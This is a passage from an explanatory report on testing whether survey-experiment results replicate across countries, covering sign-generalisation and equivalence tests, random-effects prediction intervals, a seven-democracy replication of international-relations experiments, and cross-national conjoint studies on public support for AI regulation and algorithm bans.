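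A count of supporting estimates can also overstate support across countries. Egami and Hartman applied their test to four survey experiments by the political scientist Martin Bisgaard, one in the United States and three in Denmark, on how voters assign responsibility for good and bad economic news. The prediction held for 11 of 12 estimates among opposition supporters and 8 of 12 among supporters of the governing party. But the 12 estimates came from only two countries and included several outcomes from the same respondents, which is a good reason to use the Bonferroni-type rule. "11 of 12" therefore doesn't show broad support across countries. Counting countries would require one estimate from each.

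### From the studied countries to an unstudied one

The count covers only the seven countries in the study. To draw a conclusion about an eighth, such as Japan, researchers must assume that the effect there lies between the smallest and largest true effects in the studied countries. Egami and Hartman call this the range assumption. If it holds and all seven effects are positive, the effect in Japan must also be positive.

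Only the result for all seven countries extends to Japan in this way. If the true effect is 4 to 6 points in six countries but −1 in G, an effect of −0.5 in Japan would be within the range but have the opposite sign to the main finding. Researchers therefore have to base a claim about Japan on the p-value for "all 7", which is the largest of the seven countries' p-values. In the example it is 0.30, so the test is inconclusive about Japan despite strong evidence in most of the studied countries.

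Checking significance country by country is correct only for testing whether the effect has the predicted sign in every country. If the effect is significant in that direction at the 5% level in each country, researchers can make that claim at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. They go wrong when they apply the same reasoning to "most countries".

Researchers cannot test the range assumption without running the experiment in Japan, but they can make it more plausible by including countries where they expect especially small and especially large effects. For Bisgaard's experiments, Egami and Hartman consider the assumption reasonable for Germany, which resembles Denmark politically and geographically and the United States in economic weight.

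It is much less plausible that an effect keeps its direction in a country outside the study's range on a trait that matters. If Germany were the least trusting country in the sample, the study would not show how people in a less trusting country, such as Greece, react to government testing. A country can also be within the range on each trait but combine the traits in a new way. A sample might include countries with low trust in government and countries with little concern about AI, but none with both. In a country with both, the effect could be lower than in any country studied.

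The assumption can also fail over time. A scandal at a national testing agency could push the effect below the lowest value researchers measured, even in a country they had studied.

Adding countries makes the range assumption more credible but reduces precision if the total number of respondents is fixed. Suppose seven countries have true effects that are each three standard errors above zero. The chance that all seven pass a one-sided test is about 53%. Spreading the same respondents over 14 countries with the same true effects increases each standard error by a factor of √2, which lowers the chance that all 14 pass to about 0.5%. Egami and Hartman still advise researchers to put a credible range first, because better designs can recover some precision but nothing can make up for a missing range. On these figures, though, 14 half-sized surveys would almost never produce a positive finding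 about an unstudied country, so adding countries requires a larger budget.

### The average effect and the effect in the next country

Researchers can also combine all the estimates into one average, which is called a meta-analysis. The random-effects version, as Cochrane's *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan* sets out, allows each study to have its own true effect. (Cochrane is an organisation that reviews medical evidence.) For countries, the model is:

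estimate in country i = μ + uᵢ + εᵢ

Here μ is the average effect across countries. The term uᵢ is the amount by which the true effect in country i differs from that average, and it follows a normal distribution with variance τ². The term εᵢ is chance error, with variance SEᵢ². The estimate of μ is a weighted average in which each country has the weight:

wᵢ = 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²)

The between-country variance τ² measures how much the true effects vary. When all the standard errors are equal, a simple estimate is the variance of the country estimates minus SE², or zero if that is negative. In the seven-country example, the variance of the estimates is 2.97 and SE² is 4, so the estimated τ² is zero. The estimates vary no more than they would by chance if the true effect were the same everywhere. Their average is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 5.9. So even if the estimate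 for G looks like a failure to replicate, the true effect there may be no different from the others.

An effect may vary across countries even when the estimated variation is zero. *Large-Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research* (McShane, Tackett and colleagues, 2019) points out that with few studies, the standard methods underestimate variation and produce estimates of zero implausibly often. In the example, if τ were really 2 points, the country estimates would still be at least this similar about one time in ten.

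Now suppose that the seven effects had been 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 points, again with standard errors of 2. The average is 6. The variance of the estimates is 10.67, so τ² is about 6.67 and τ is about 2.6 points. The standard error of the average is √(10.67 / 7) ≈ 1.23, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 9.0. (This interval uses the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, which Cochrane recommends when there are more than two studies and the estimated τ² is above zero.)

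That confidence interval describes the average country. It may not reflect the effect in a future study, as Al Amer and Lin (2021), in *Empirical assessment of prediction intervals in Cochrane meta-analyses*, point out. For a new country, researchers need a prediction interval, which also includes the variation between countries. A common version is:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE(μ̂)²)

Hats mark estimates, and t is the critical value from a t-distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, or 2.57 for seven countries. The interval is 6 ± 2.57 × √(6.67 + 1.52), or −1.4 to 13.4 points. The average effect is clearly positive, but the effect in another country could be negative.

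Most of the doubt about the sign comes from having only seven countries. If μ were exactly 6 and τ exactly 2.6, about 95% of countries would have effects between 0.9 and 11.1 points, and about 1% would have a negative effect.

Ignoring variation between countries makes results look more certain than they are. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* reports that 26 of 31 Cochrane reviews that did not use a random-effects model showed signs of moderate or large variation between studies.

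The prediction interval assumes that effects are normally distributed across countries, and seven countries are too few to check this. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, say that random-effects results need careful interpretation because of this assumption. The model also treats the countries' effects as random draws from the same distribution as the effect in a new country, although researchers choose countries on purpose. Slough and Tyson object to this on principle, arguing that differences arising from settings or research designs are systematic, and that giving them a convenient probability distribution "effectively sweeps the problem under the rug".

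The range assumption and the random-effects model can therefore lead to different conclusions from the same data. For the first set of seven countries, the sign-generalisation test does not settle the sign of the effect in Japan, while the meta-analysis suggests a positive effect of about 4 points. In the meta-analysis, the strong results in A to F offset the weak one in G, which is justified only if G is the same kind of country. If G is the only one-party state in the sample, researchers have reason to doubt that it is, and an average across all seven would hide any such difference.

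### Testing whether any signs conflict

Slough and Tyson's sign-comparison test instead starts from the hypothesis that all the effects have the same sign, and researchers reject that hypothesis only if they find strong evidence that the signs differ. With two countries, the test uses the product of the two estimates, which is negative when the estimates have opposite signs.

With more countries, researchers test two hypotheses and need to reject both:

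- All the effects are negative. A clearly positive estimate in any country is evidence against this. Researchers take the smallest one-sided p-value for a positive effect and multiply it by the number of countries.
- All the effects are positive. A clearly negative estimate in any country is evidence against this, and researchers make the same calculation with the p-values for a negative effect.

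The p-value of the test is the larger of the two results. In the original example, the evidence against "all negative" is strong (7 × 0.001 = 0.007). There is no evidence against "all positive", since even the estimate for G is above zero, so the p-value is 1. If the estimate for G were −4, the one-sided p-value for a negative effect there would be 0.023, or 0.16 after multiplying by 7, which is too high to reject "all positive". At −5, the multiplied p-value would be 0.043, and researchers could conclude that the direction of the effect differs between countries.

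Passing the sign-comparison test is weak evidence of replication. Seven tiny surveys with very uncertain results would almost certainly pass, because none would produce a clear conflict. The sign-generalisation test is better for testing whether an effect replicates, because it requires evidence that the effect does, and a poor study fails it. The sign-comparison test is more useful for checking a suspicion that an argument backfires somewhere.

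Researchers can attribute conflicting results to differences between countries only if the studies are harmonised. Otherwise the conflict could come from differences in wording. Slough and Tyson show that researchers can instead use the estimate-comparison test to detect mismatched designs if they assume that the effect is the same size everywhere. The sign-comparison test cannot be used this way, because knowing that two effects share a sign does not establish how far apart they should be.

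### Whether a consistent sign is enough

McShane and colleagues argue that if effect sizes vary enough, a finding "does not seem particularly replicable" even when the sign never changes. They think large unexplained variation means that the theory is missing something important. By this standard, a positive effect in every country may not be enough to show that a finding replicates, though many researchers would count it as a success.

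Their evidence comes from psychology, where teams have repeated the same experiment in many places. The Many Labs project ran 16 experiments on 6,344 people in 36 samples, using identical materials. Fourteen of the effects held up overall, and the size of all 14 varied between samples. On average, an estimated 40% of the variation in results was real rather than due to chance. This percentage is called I², and in the second seven-country example above it is 6.67 / 10.67, or about 63%. Even when McShane and colleagues compared only participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk on seven different days, nine of the 14 effects showed some variation.

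McShane and colleagues illustrate the problem with anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on a number one has just seen. Researchers show people a number that is clearly too small or too large and ask them to estimate the distance between San Francisco and New York. Suppose the number affected everyone in the expected direction, but affected Europeans much more than Americans. McShane and colleagues would go beyond declaring a successful replication and investigate whether people who know more about a subject are less easily influenced, testing that with a question about European cities.

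The reply rests on Slough and Tyson's point that researchers should test the direction of an effect because most theories predict only that. They add that the size of an effect can vary even when the mechanism is the same. For example, a drug that works only on women will have a smaller average effect in a sample with more men. Similarly, suppose a warning about AI raises support for regulation by 10 points among people who have heard little about AI and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be 8 points in a country where 80% of people have heard little about AI and 4 points in one where 40% have.

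McShane and colleagues could accept this example and still say that the theory should include what people have heard. That seems right when researchers can measure what people have heard, because they can then compare the effect among similar people in each country. If this closes the gap between countries, the theory has improved; otherwise, something else about the countries matters.

Lundgren and Tallberg's safety effect was 12.5 points overall, but only 3.0 in India and 1.3 in China. Both estimates are positive, with one-sided p-values of about 0.03, so a sign test could count both countries as supporting the finding. That would be a fair conclusion about the theory that people prefer safety to innovation, but a poor guide for a government deciding whether a safety label would win over the Chinese public. With a large enough sample, even an effect of a tenth of a point passes a sign test,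 so researchers should report effect sizes alongside the count of countries with positive effects.

### Showing that there is no effect

None of the tests above can show that an argument has no effect in any country, because a result can be insignificant when the sample is too small to detect a real effect.

Egami and Hartman's supplement gives an example from Metaketa I, a coordinated project that tested whether giving voters information about politicians' performance affected their turnout and vote choice at six sites in five countries. They separated good news from bad, which gave 12 estimates for each outcome, and only one of the 24 was significant. The sign-generalisation test did not support an effect in even one case. Egami and Hartman note that researchers who want to claim that the lack of an effect generalises need an equivalence test.

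In an equivalence test, researchers first decide how small an effect would have to be to count as negligible, say 3 points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests:

- Is the effect significantly above −3?
- Is it significantly below +3?

Researchers can conclude that the effect is negligible if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3 points. Country G fails this test because its interval runs from −2.2 to 4.3 points. Researchers therefore cannot conclude either that government testing raises support in G or that its effect there is negligible.

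Researchers have to set the equivalence margin in advance, since almost any effect would count as negligible under a wide enough margin. Egami and Hartman caution that a null interpretation of Metaketa I would be post hoc, because the project's original plan did not include it. Claiming that an effect is negligible in every country also requires each country to pass its own equivalence test.

This takes large samples. If the true effect is zero, a survey needs a standard error of about 1 point to have an 80% chance of confirming that the effect is within 3 points of zero. The surveys in the example had standard errors of 2 points, so each would need nearly four times as many respondents.

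## What repeating other political survey experiments abroad has shown

Political scientists have already applied the sign-generalisation test to American experiments on war, torture and foreign investment. Like detailed polls on frontier AI, experiments on international relations come mostly from the United States. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) reviewed 369 of them in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* and found that nearly 60% used American respondents. They then repeated four prominent American experiments in seven democracies. The results are a useful benchmark for how well American findings on AI rules might hold in other countries.

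### Four American experiments in seven democracies

The researchers limited themselves to democracies, because two of the theories apply only there. They favoured large economies, took countries from different regions and checked that the set varied on the traits most likely to change the effects. This gave them Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. In January and February 2023 they surveyed about 3,000 attentive people in each country through the panel company Cint. Everyone took part in all four experiments, in random order:

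- **Democratic peace.** A foreign country is developing nuclear weapons, and respondents read either that it is a democracy or that it is not. The theory predicts less support for attacking a democracy.
- **Audience costs.** A leader either stays out of a foreign conflict or threatens to intervene and then backs down. The theory predicts lower approval for the leader who backs down.
- **International law.** Some respondents read that torturing captured fighters would break treaties their country has signed. The theory predicts that this lowers support for torture.
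- **Reciprocity.** Another country makes it either harder or easier for foreign companies to buy its firms. The theory predicts that people want their own country to do the same.

The study's supplement, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, reports the effects below. Leader approval is on a seven-point scale, and the other outcomes are on a five-point scale.

| Country | Democratic peace | Audience costs | International law | Reciprocity |
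|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.21 | −0.87 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| Germany | −0.24 | −0.91 | −0.08 | +0.29 |
| India | −0.01 | −0.29 | −0.09 | +0.29 |
| Israel | −0.33 | −0.75 | −0.14 | +0.55 |
| Japan | −0.10 | −0.65 | −0.11 | +0.08 |
| Nigeria | −0.09 | −0.52 | −0.44 | +0.98 |
| United States | −0.24 | −0.64 | −0.23 | +0.42 |
| All seven, pooled | −0.18 | −0.66 | −0.19 | +0.44 |
| Original American study | −0.40 | −1.36 | −0.20 | Coded differently |

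All 28 estimates were in the predicted direction, and 25 were statistically significant. The sign-generalisation test supported the prediction in all seven countries for audience costs and reciprocity, and in five of seven for the democratic peace and international law. The two international law results that fell short did so narrowly, with p-values of about 0.05.

The record is a weaker guide to an eighth country. Under the range assumption, only the two experiments that passed in all seven countries support a claim about a democracy outside the study. The prediction interval described earlier is a stricter test. Calculated from the published estimates, it runs from −1.2 to −0.1 for audience costs, so the next democracy should also show the effect. For the democratic peace it runs from −0.45 to 0.11, which includes zero. The interval for reciprocity also includes zero, partly because Nigeria's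 effect was so large. In a random-effects model, an unusually strong positive effect increases the estimated variation between countries, which widens the interval in both directions.

### Effects that shrank at home too

The pooled effects for audience costs and the democratic peace were about half the size of those in the original studies, the reciprocity effect was about two-thirds the size, and the international law effect was about the same. The effects were also smaller in the new American samples than in the original ones (0.64 instead of 1.36 for audience costs, and 0.24 instead of 0.40 for the democratic peace), so weaker responses abroad do not explain most of the shrinkage.

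Published effects often shrink when researchers repeat a study. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 55% produced a significant result in the original pattern, and 9% produced one in an opposing pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some decline is expected because a study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to reach significance and be chosen for replication. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues also simplified the original texts, which may have changed the effects.

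Researchers who repeat an American AI governance experiment in another country should compare their results with those from a new American sample, not with the published American results.

### The null result in India

The democratic peace experiment had essentially no effect in India, where support for an attack was 0.01 points lower when the target was a democracy. The researchers had planned checks for such a case. More than 85% of Indian respondents found the scenario plausible. Their support for an attack was already high, at 3.75 out of 5, but support was higher among Israelis (3.99), who showed the largest effect.

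Many Indians pictured Pakistan or China, whichever version they read. This could have hidden an effect, but the effect appeared in Israel and Japan, where people were more likely to settle on a single country (Iran for Israelis, North Korea for Japanese). Indians also failed more of the questions that tested whether they had taken in the text. Restricting the analysis to the 824 who passed these questions in the other experiments barely changed the estimate, to −0.03. Inattention also seems unlikely to explain the result because Indians responded as strongly as Germans in the reciprocity experiment.

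The best-supported explanation is that Indian respondents expressed weaker support for democratic norms, averaging 2.8 out of 5 compared with 3.2 in the other countries. Across all seven countries, each extra point of support strengthened the effect of the democracy label by 0.13 points. This 0.4-point difference would account for only about 0.05 points (0.4 × 0.13) of the 0.19-point gap between India and the average of the other six. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues suggest that conflict with Pakistan, at times a democracy, has taught Indians that democracies can be dangerous, but they did not measure this belief, so it remains a guess.

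### Low treatment effect heterogeneity

Bassan-Nygate and colleagues attribute the consistency of their results mainly to low treatment effect heterogeneity, meaning that different people respond similarly to the treatment text. When they do, even an unrepresentative sample gives the right average effect, as Coppock (2018) explains in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*.

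The samples differed significantly from the American one in 33 of 36 comparisons of traits such as age, education and hawkishness (willingness to use military force). Some of the differences were large, with Nigerian respondents about 12 years younger than Americans on average. This is evidence against the possibility that the results matched because online panels attract similar people everywhere.

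The researchers also looked for people who responded in the opposite direction. The democracy label had a larger effect on people who valued democratic norms, and the mention of treaties had a larger effect on people who felt bound by international law. But these traits changed the size of the average effects without reversing them.

A further test looked for variation in the effects that the measured traits might have missed. If a text moves everyone's answers by the same amount, the answers of those who read it have the same distribution as the other group's, shifted along the scale. The test removes the average effect and checks whether the two distributions still differ in shape by more than chance would explain. It found evidence of varying effects in 9 of the 28 cases. In the other 19, the effects may still have varied, but by too little for the test to detect.

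Low heterogeneity explains the direction of the effects better than their size. Depending on the experiment, 83% to 98% of the variation between country estimates was real rather than due to chance. The effect of reciprocity was 12 times as large in Nigeria as in Japan. If individuals within each country respond much alike, variation this large must come from something that differs between countries.

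The largest body of evidence for low heterogeneity comes from within the United States. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) compared 27 survey experiments on national samples with repeats on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, using 101,745 responses in total. It compared the original and repeated effects within 16 groups, such as women, conservatives and people over 60. The two effects differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons, but no comparison had two significant effects with opposite signs.

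The groups that responded most strongly in the original experiment were mostly different from those that did in the repeat. Most group effects were close to the overall average, so the apparent differences between groups were largely noise. This is a reason to distrust claims that an argument about AI works especially well on one party or age group, unless a second sample shows the same pattern.

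All the respondents in those 27 pairs lived in the United States, so the comparison tests whether results hold across different U.S. samples, not across countries. None of the experiments were conjoints, the design that Lundgren and Tallberg used to study AI rules.

Researchers disagree about how far the wider evidence supports optimism about replication across countries. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* reviews projects in which many laboratories ran the same study, and concludes that differences between populations matter much less than differences in research design and analysis. Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua, in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, object that any such conclusion depends on which populations researchers sample. In *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that most of the samples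 came from rich Western countries and that effects may vary more elsewhere.

### A treatment that changed direction

Bassan-Nygate and colleagues also included a treatment that they expected to divide people. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, had argued that a leader who threatens force and backs down can lose approval for two reasons. People may dislike the threat itself (a belligerence cost) or the failure to act on it (an inconsistency cost). To separate them, the researchers added a third version in which the leader follows through:

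belligerence effect = approval after following through − approval after staying out

inconsistency effect = approval after backing down − approval after following through

The audience cost is the sum of the inconsistency effect and the belligerence effect. The inconsistency effect was negative in all seven countries, but the belligerence effect was positive in three, negative in two and indistinguishable from zero in two.

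Across all respondents, hawks rewarded the leader for using force and doves punished the leader for it. The supplement's regression estimates the belligerence effect as −0.80 + 0.34 × hawkishness, with hawkishness measured from 1 to 5, so the effect turns positive above a hawkishness of about 2.35. The table compares each country's actual effect with the effect this equation predicts from the country's average hawkishness.

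| Country | Average hawkishness | Predicted belligerence effect | Actual belligerence effect | Inconsistency effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.55 | +0.41 | +0.53 | −0.82 |
| United States | 3.30 | +0.32 | +0.38 | −1.02 |
| Israel | 3.28 | +0.31 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Nigeria | 3.06 | +0.24 | +1.44 | −1.96 |
| Brazil | 2.75 | +0.13 | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| Germany | 2.49 | +0.05 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
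| Japan | 2.18 | −0.06 | +0.08 | −0.73 |

The predictions are close for India and the United States. Israelis, however, were as hawkish as Americans but responded in the opposite direction. Hawks and doves differed significantly in Brazil, Germany, Japan and the United States, but hardly at all in India, Israel and Nigeria. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues attribute much of the variation between countries to hawkishness, but on these figures it explains only a small part. They suggest that Israelis may see little national interest in distant disputes because they have security problems of their own.

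The American effect also reversed over time. Following through lowered approval by 0.56 points in Kertzer and Brutger's original study but raised it by 0.38 in 2023. The vignette describes one country invading its neighbour, and the researchers suspect that the war in Ukraine had made intervention more popular. A conditional effect can therefore fail to replicate even in the country where researchers first found it.

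The same results show that an effect can be similar in different countries for different reasons. The audience cost was similar in Israel (−0.75) and the United States (−0.64), but Israelis mainly disapproved of the use of force, while Americans approved of it and disapproved of the retreat. With only the original two versions, researchers would have seen a successful replication and could have assumed that the mechanism was the same.

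Researchers have a similar dispute about the democratic peace experiment. Some have argued that Americans take "democracy" to suggest that a country's people are mostly white, and that race explains their reluctance to attack. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the data and found that respondents describing the country in their own words almost never mentioned race. The effect of democracy also remained when the text specified the country's racial make-up. Weeks helped design the original experiment and the seven-country replication, so she has a stake in the outcome, but the evidence she and Tomz cite comes largely from their critics' experiments.

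### Democracies, online panels and chosen experiments

Bassan-Nygate and colleagues selected experiments that had produced robust effects in the United States and tested theories meant to apply widely, so their success rate is probably higher than researchers should expect from typical American experiments.

The study also leaves out one-party states such as China, where the evidence on the democratic peace is mixed. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* reports that the Chinese public was as reluctant as Western publics to use force against democracies. *How 'Democratic' is the Democratic Peace?* describes an experiment that also varied whether the United Nations had approved the use of force. Brazilians were less willing to attack a democracy, but Chinese respondents did not distinguish between democracies and other countries once the researchers took UN approval into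 account. The two Chinese results may differ because the experiments were designed differently, so they do not settle whether regime type matters to the Chinese public.

All seven samples came from online panels and included only people who passed attention checks. The researchers also tested how much a population would have to differ from each sample for the effect to disappear. For 21 of the 28 results, it would have to differ by more than Mechanical Turk workers differ from the American public. The other seven results are more fragile, and three of them come from India and Nigeria.

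The closest precedent for a conjoint comes from European opinion on migration. *How economic, humanitarian, and religious concerns shape European attitudes toward asylum seekers* reports an experiment in which 18,000 voters in 15 countries evaluated profiles of asylum seekers that varied on nine attributes. Voters favoured applicants who were more employable, had more consistent testimony or were Christian rather than Muslim, and these preferences were similar across respondents. A conjoint can therefore give consistent results in many countries, though all the countries in this study were European.

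### Which AI treatments are likely to travel

These results suggest asking, before repeating any AI experiment abroad, whether anyone has a reason to respond in the opposite direction. Almost nobody prefers a leader who breaks a promise, but people disagree about whether using force is good. The table applies this question to some AI governance treatments. Its classifications are predictions that the experiments in the following sections can test.

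| AI treatment | Who might respond in the opposite direction | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| A human checks the software's decision | People who trust software more than officials | General |
| A rule promotes safety rather than innovation | People who put economic growth ahead of precaution | General, though its size may vary |
| Government rather than companies tests AI models | People who trust companies more than the state | Conditional |
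| A text warns that a rival country is ahead in AI | People who want to race, if others respond by wanting a treaty | Conditional |
| A rule applies internationally rather than nationally | People in countries with leading AI companies | Conditional |

The safety treatment is the hardest to classify. Lundgren and Tallberg found a positive average effect even in China and India, but the effect in those countries was so small that many individuals may have preferred innovation.

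Researchers can check the original country's data for signs that an effect might reverse abroad. Suppose an American experiment finds that government testing changes support for a rule by −0.6 + 0.2 × trust, where trust in government runs from 1 to 7. The effect is +0.2 points at an average trust of 4 but −0.2 at an average of 2. If the study reported only the average American effect, government testing would look popular, and readers would not see that it could reduce support in a less trusting country.

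In the belligerence results, hawkishness strengthened the effect by 0.39 points per unit in the United States and 0.91 in Germany, but made almost no difference in Israel. An equation based on the American data would have correctly predicted that the effect could change direction, but it would have predicted the wrong direction for Israel. If an AI treatment's effect is conditional, researchers would learn more from a second country where the opposite response seems likely than from a larger American sample.

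## Choices between kinds of AI rules and AI bans

Most people want protection from harm, but they differ in how far they trust governments and companies. If this is also true of AI, people in different countries should agree that rules ought to put safety first but disagree about who should write them. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment tests this directly because it varied a rule's purpose, its author and the level at which it applies. It included Americans, so it also shows which findings from a US-only survey would have held in the other six countries. Ehret's older experiment had no American sample, but it came closer to the question of a ban because participants chose which of two algorithms the law should prohibit.

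### The average across seven countries

Before collecting data, Lundgren and Tallberg registered predictions that people would favour safety over innovation, governments over technology firms, and international over national rules. Each of their 14,239 respondents judged nine pairs of proposals, and on average all three predictions held. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that respondents chose a proposal.

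| Feature | All nine pairs | Workplace | Policing | Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rather than innovation | +12.5 | +12.1 | +11.8 | +13.7 |
| Government rather than firms | +2.9 | +0.6 | +4.6 | +3.4 |
| International rather than national | +2.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The safety effect is about four times as large as the other two and nearly the same in all three areas. Only the +0.6 effect of government rules in the workplace is too small to distinguish from zero.

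These effects understate how people chose when two proposals actually differed on a feature. Each proposal could face seven possible rivals, and four of the seven had the other purpose. The share of people who pick safety when the rival offers innovation is therefore:

share choosing safety = 0.5 + (7/8) × effect

An effect of 12.5 points means about 61% chose safety and 39% chose innovation. The split between government and firms was closer to 52.5% and 47.5%.

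These preferences were mild. A safety purpose raised a proposal's rating by 0.22 points on the scale from 1 to 7. The best-liked combination (safety, government, international) averaged about 4.8 and the least-liked (innovation, firms, national) about 4.5. Both are above the midpoint of 4, so the average respondent slightly favoured even the least popular kind of regulation.

The preference for government rules also depended on when people answered. It was 4.0 points stronger if an area came second in the survey than if it came first, and 2.9 points stronger if it came third. Because the average effect was 2.9 points, the effect in the first area must have been only about:

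2.9 − (0 + 4.0 + 2.9) / 3 ≈ 0.6 points

People apparently had almost no preference about who should write AI rules until they had compared a few pairs of rules. A replication with three pairs instead of nine could therefore miss the preference for government-written rules in a country where the full survey would find it. The safety effect did not change significantly with the order of the pairs.

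### Results in each country

The pooled figures are averages of seven national results, weighted about equally, and these results sometimes have opposite signs. Without China, the pooled preference for government rules would fall from 2.9 points to about 1.6. The next table gives the national effects, with standard errors in brackets.

| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
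|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 (1.2) | +5.2 (1.5) | +3.4 (1.5) |
| Germany | +21.0 (0.7) | +5.7 (0.8) | +4.2 (0.7) |
| United States | +16.8 (0.7) | +2.8 (0.8) | +0.4 (0.7) |
| South Africa | +14.2 (1.8) | −3.0 (1.8) | +7.0 (1.6) |
| Brazil | +9.3 (0.9) | −2.6 (0.9) | +4.6 (0.8) |
| India | +3.0 (1.6) | +1.6 (1.6) | +5.4 (1.4) |
| China | +1.3 (0.7) | +10.5 (0.7) | −4.0 (0.7) |

All seven safety effects are positive, but two are small. When the purposes differed, 69% of Britons chose the safety proposal, compared with 53% of Indians and 51% of Chinese. The effect in China is not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

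In their main text, Lundgren and Tallberg name only China as falling short of significance, but in their supplement they say that India falls just short too. Their regression results support the supplement. The Indian estimate is 3.04 points with a standard error of 1.63, a ratio of 1.87, which is below the 1.96 required for significance at the 5% level. A single asterisk marks the Indian figure, although the key to another table in the supplement defines one asterisk as p < 0.05, which this estimate does not meet.

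A country's level of support for regulation is also a poor predictor of which rules its respondents choose. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 out of 7, and Britons came next at 5.54, but the two countries are at opposite ends of the table on safety.

Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments to write the rules. Brazilians slightly favoured technology firms. South Africans leaned towards firms by a similar amount, but the estimate for South Africa is less precise and not significant at the 5% level. Indians had no clear preference.

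Brazilians and South Africans leaned towards having firms write the rules only in questions about the workplace, where companies already make most of the decisions. Brazilians did not prefer technology firms to governments to write rules for the police or the army. Without the workplace questions, the direction of the effect would probably not have differed clearly between countries, and a replication on government authorship might have looked successful.

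People in five countries preferred international to national rules. The Chinese preferred national ones, most strongly for warfare, and Americans had no preference.

### What an American sample would have predicted

The sign-generalisation test described earlier measures how widely each registered prediction holds. The table shows the results of Fisher's version of the test on the published estimates, with a 5% error rate.

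| Prediction | American effect | The other six countries | Supported in at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety preferred to innovation | +16.8 | Positive in all six, barely so in China and India | 7 of 7 |
| Government preferred to firms | +2.8 | Clearly positive in three, unclear in India and South Africa, negative in Brazil | 4 of 7 |
| International preferred to national | +0.4 | Positive in five, negative in China | 4 of 7 |

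(The Bonferroni-type version gives five, four and five countries.)

An American sample would have predicted the direction of the safety effect in every country studied, but not its size. The American effect is more than five times the Indian one and 13 times the Chinese one, but smaller than the British and German ones. In a random-effects model, the prediction interval for a country outside the study runs from about −10 to +35 points. If the range assumption holds, the effect is positive in any country between China and Britain on the traits that matter. But the Chinese effect is so close to zero that a country slightly beyond China on those traits could easily have a negative one.

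The American preference on government rules also appeared in Britain, Germany and China, where it was stronger, but not in Brazil. The sign-comparison test, which looks for effects in opposite directions, gives a p-value of about 0.01 for this attribute, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

The American sample would have misled researchers most on whether people prefer national or international AI rules. The American estimate is precise (95% confidence interval −0.9 to +1.7 points), so someone who had surveyed only Americans would reasonably have concluded that people do not care. People in each of the other six countries did care, and those in China had the opposite preference to people in the other five.

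Policymakers usually need to choose a whole package, and the countries agree more about packages. Each share below is the average chance that respondents in a country choose the package over a rival, estimated by adding up the three effects in that country. Adding them is reasonable because Lundgren and Tallberg found little sign that people like a feature more in some combinations than in others.

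| Country | Safety, government, international | Innovation, firms, national | Most popular package |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 65% | 35% | Safety, government, international |
| Germany | 65% | 35% | Safety, government, international |
| United States | 60% | 40% | Safety, government, international |
| South Africa | 59% | 41% | Safety, firms, international (62%) |
| Brazil | 56% | 44% | Safety, firms, international (58%) |
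| India | 55% | 45% | Safety, government, international |
| China | 54% | 46% | Safety, government, national (58%) |

A safety rule made jointly by governments beats the average rival in all seven countries, although it is the favourite in only four. Lundgren and Tallberg see the EU's AI Act as the closest real example of it. They liken the package that lost everywhere to the current American approach, which relies on industry to regulate itself, and note that Americans disliked it too. Testing the two packages in the United States alone would have correctly predicted which one would win in every country, because in most countries the safety effect is large enough to outweigh disagreement on the other two features. In China, the government effect outweighs the disagreement instead.

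### Which algorithm to prohibit

In Ehret's 2019 experiment, respondents could prohibit algorithms that varied in seven features. The two economic features were the risk that people like the respondent would lose their jobs to the algorithm, and whether it would create new jobs and for whom. The three ethical features were whether the algorithm passed on personal data without consent, whether it discriminated, and whether anyone could understand how it worked. The last two were the field in which it operated and whether it had to make choices between people and things.

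Ehret predicted that the economic features would have similar effects everywhere, and that people in richer countries would care more about the ethical ones. The table shows how much each problem or benefit changed the chance that people chose to prohibit an algorithm, in percentage points, compared with an algorithm without it.

| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | United Kingdom | Chile | China | India |
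|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of job loss | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 (somewhat high risk) |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Passes on data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

The economic effects have the same direction in all five countries. They are also of similar size, as far as such small samples can show, except for job loss, where German respondents reacted somewhat more strongly than Indian and perhaps Chinese ones. The Indian figure for job loss is for a "somewhat high" risk, so it is not strictly comparable with the other countries' figures.

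The ethical effects differ much more. Germans were 13 to 22 points more sensitive to the misuse of personal data than people in India, China and Chile, and all of these gaps were significant at the 1% level. Discrimination mattered in Germany, Britain and Chile, but its effects in China and India were too small to distinguish from zero. Germans, Britons and Chileans also objected more than Chinese and Indian respondents to algorithms that were hard to understand.

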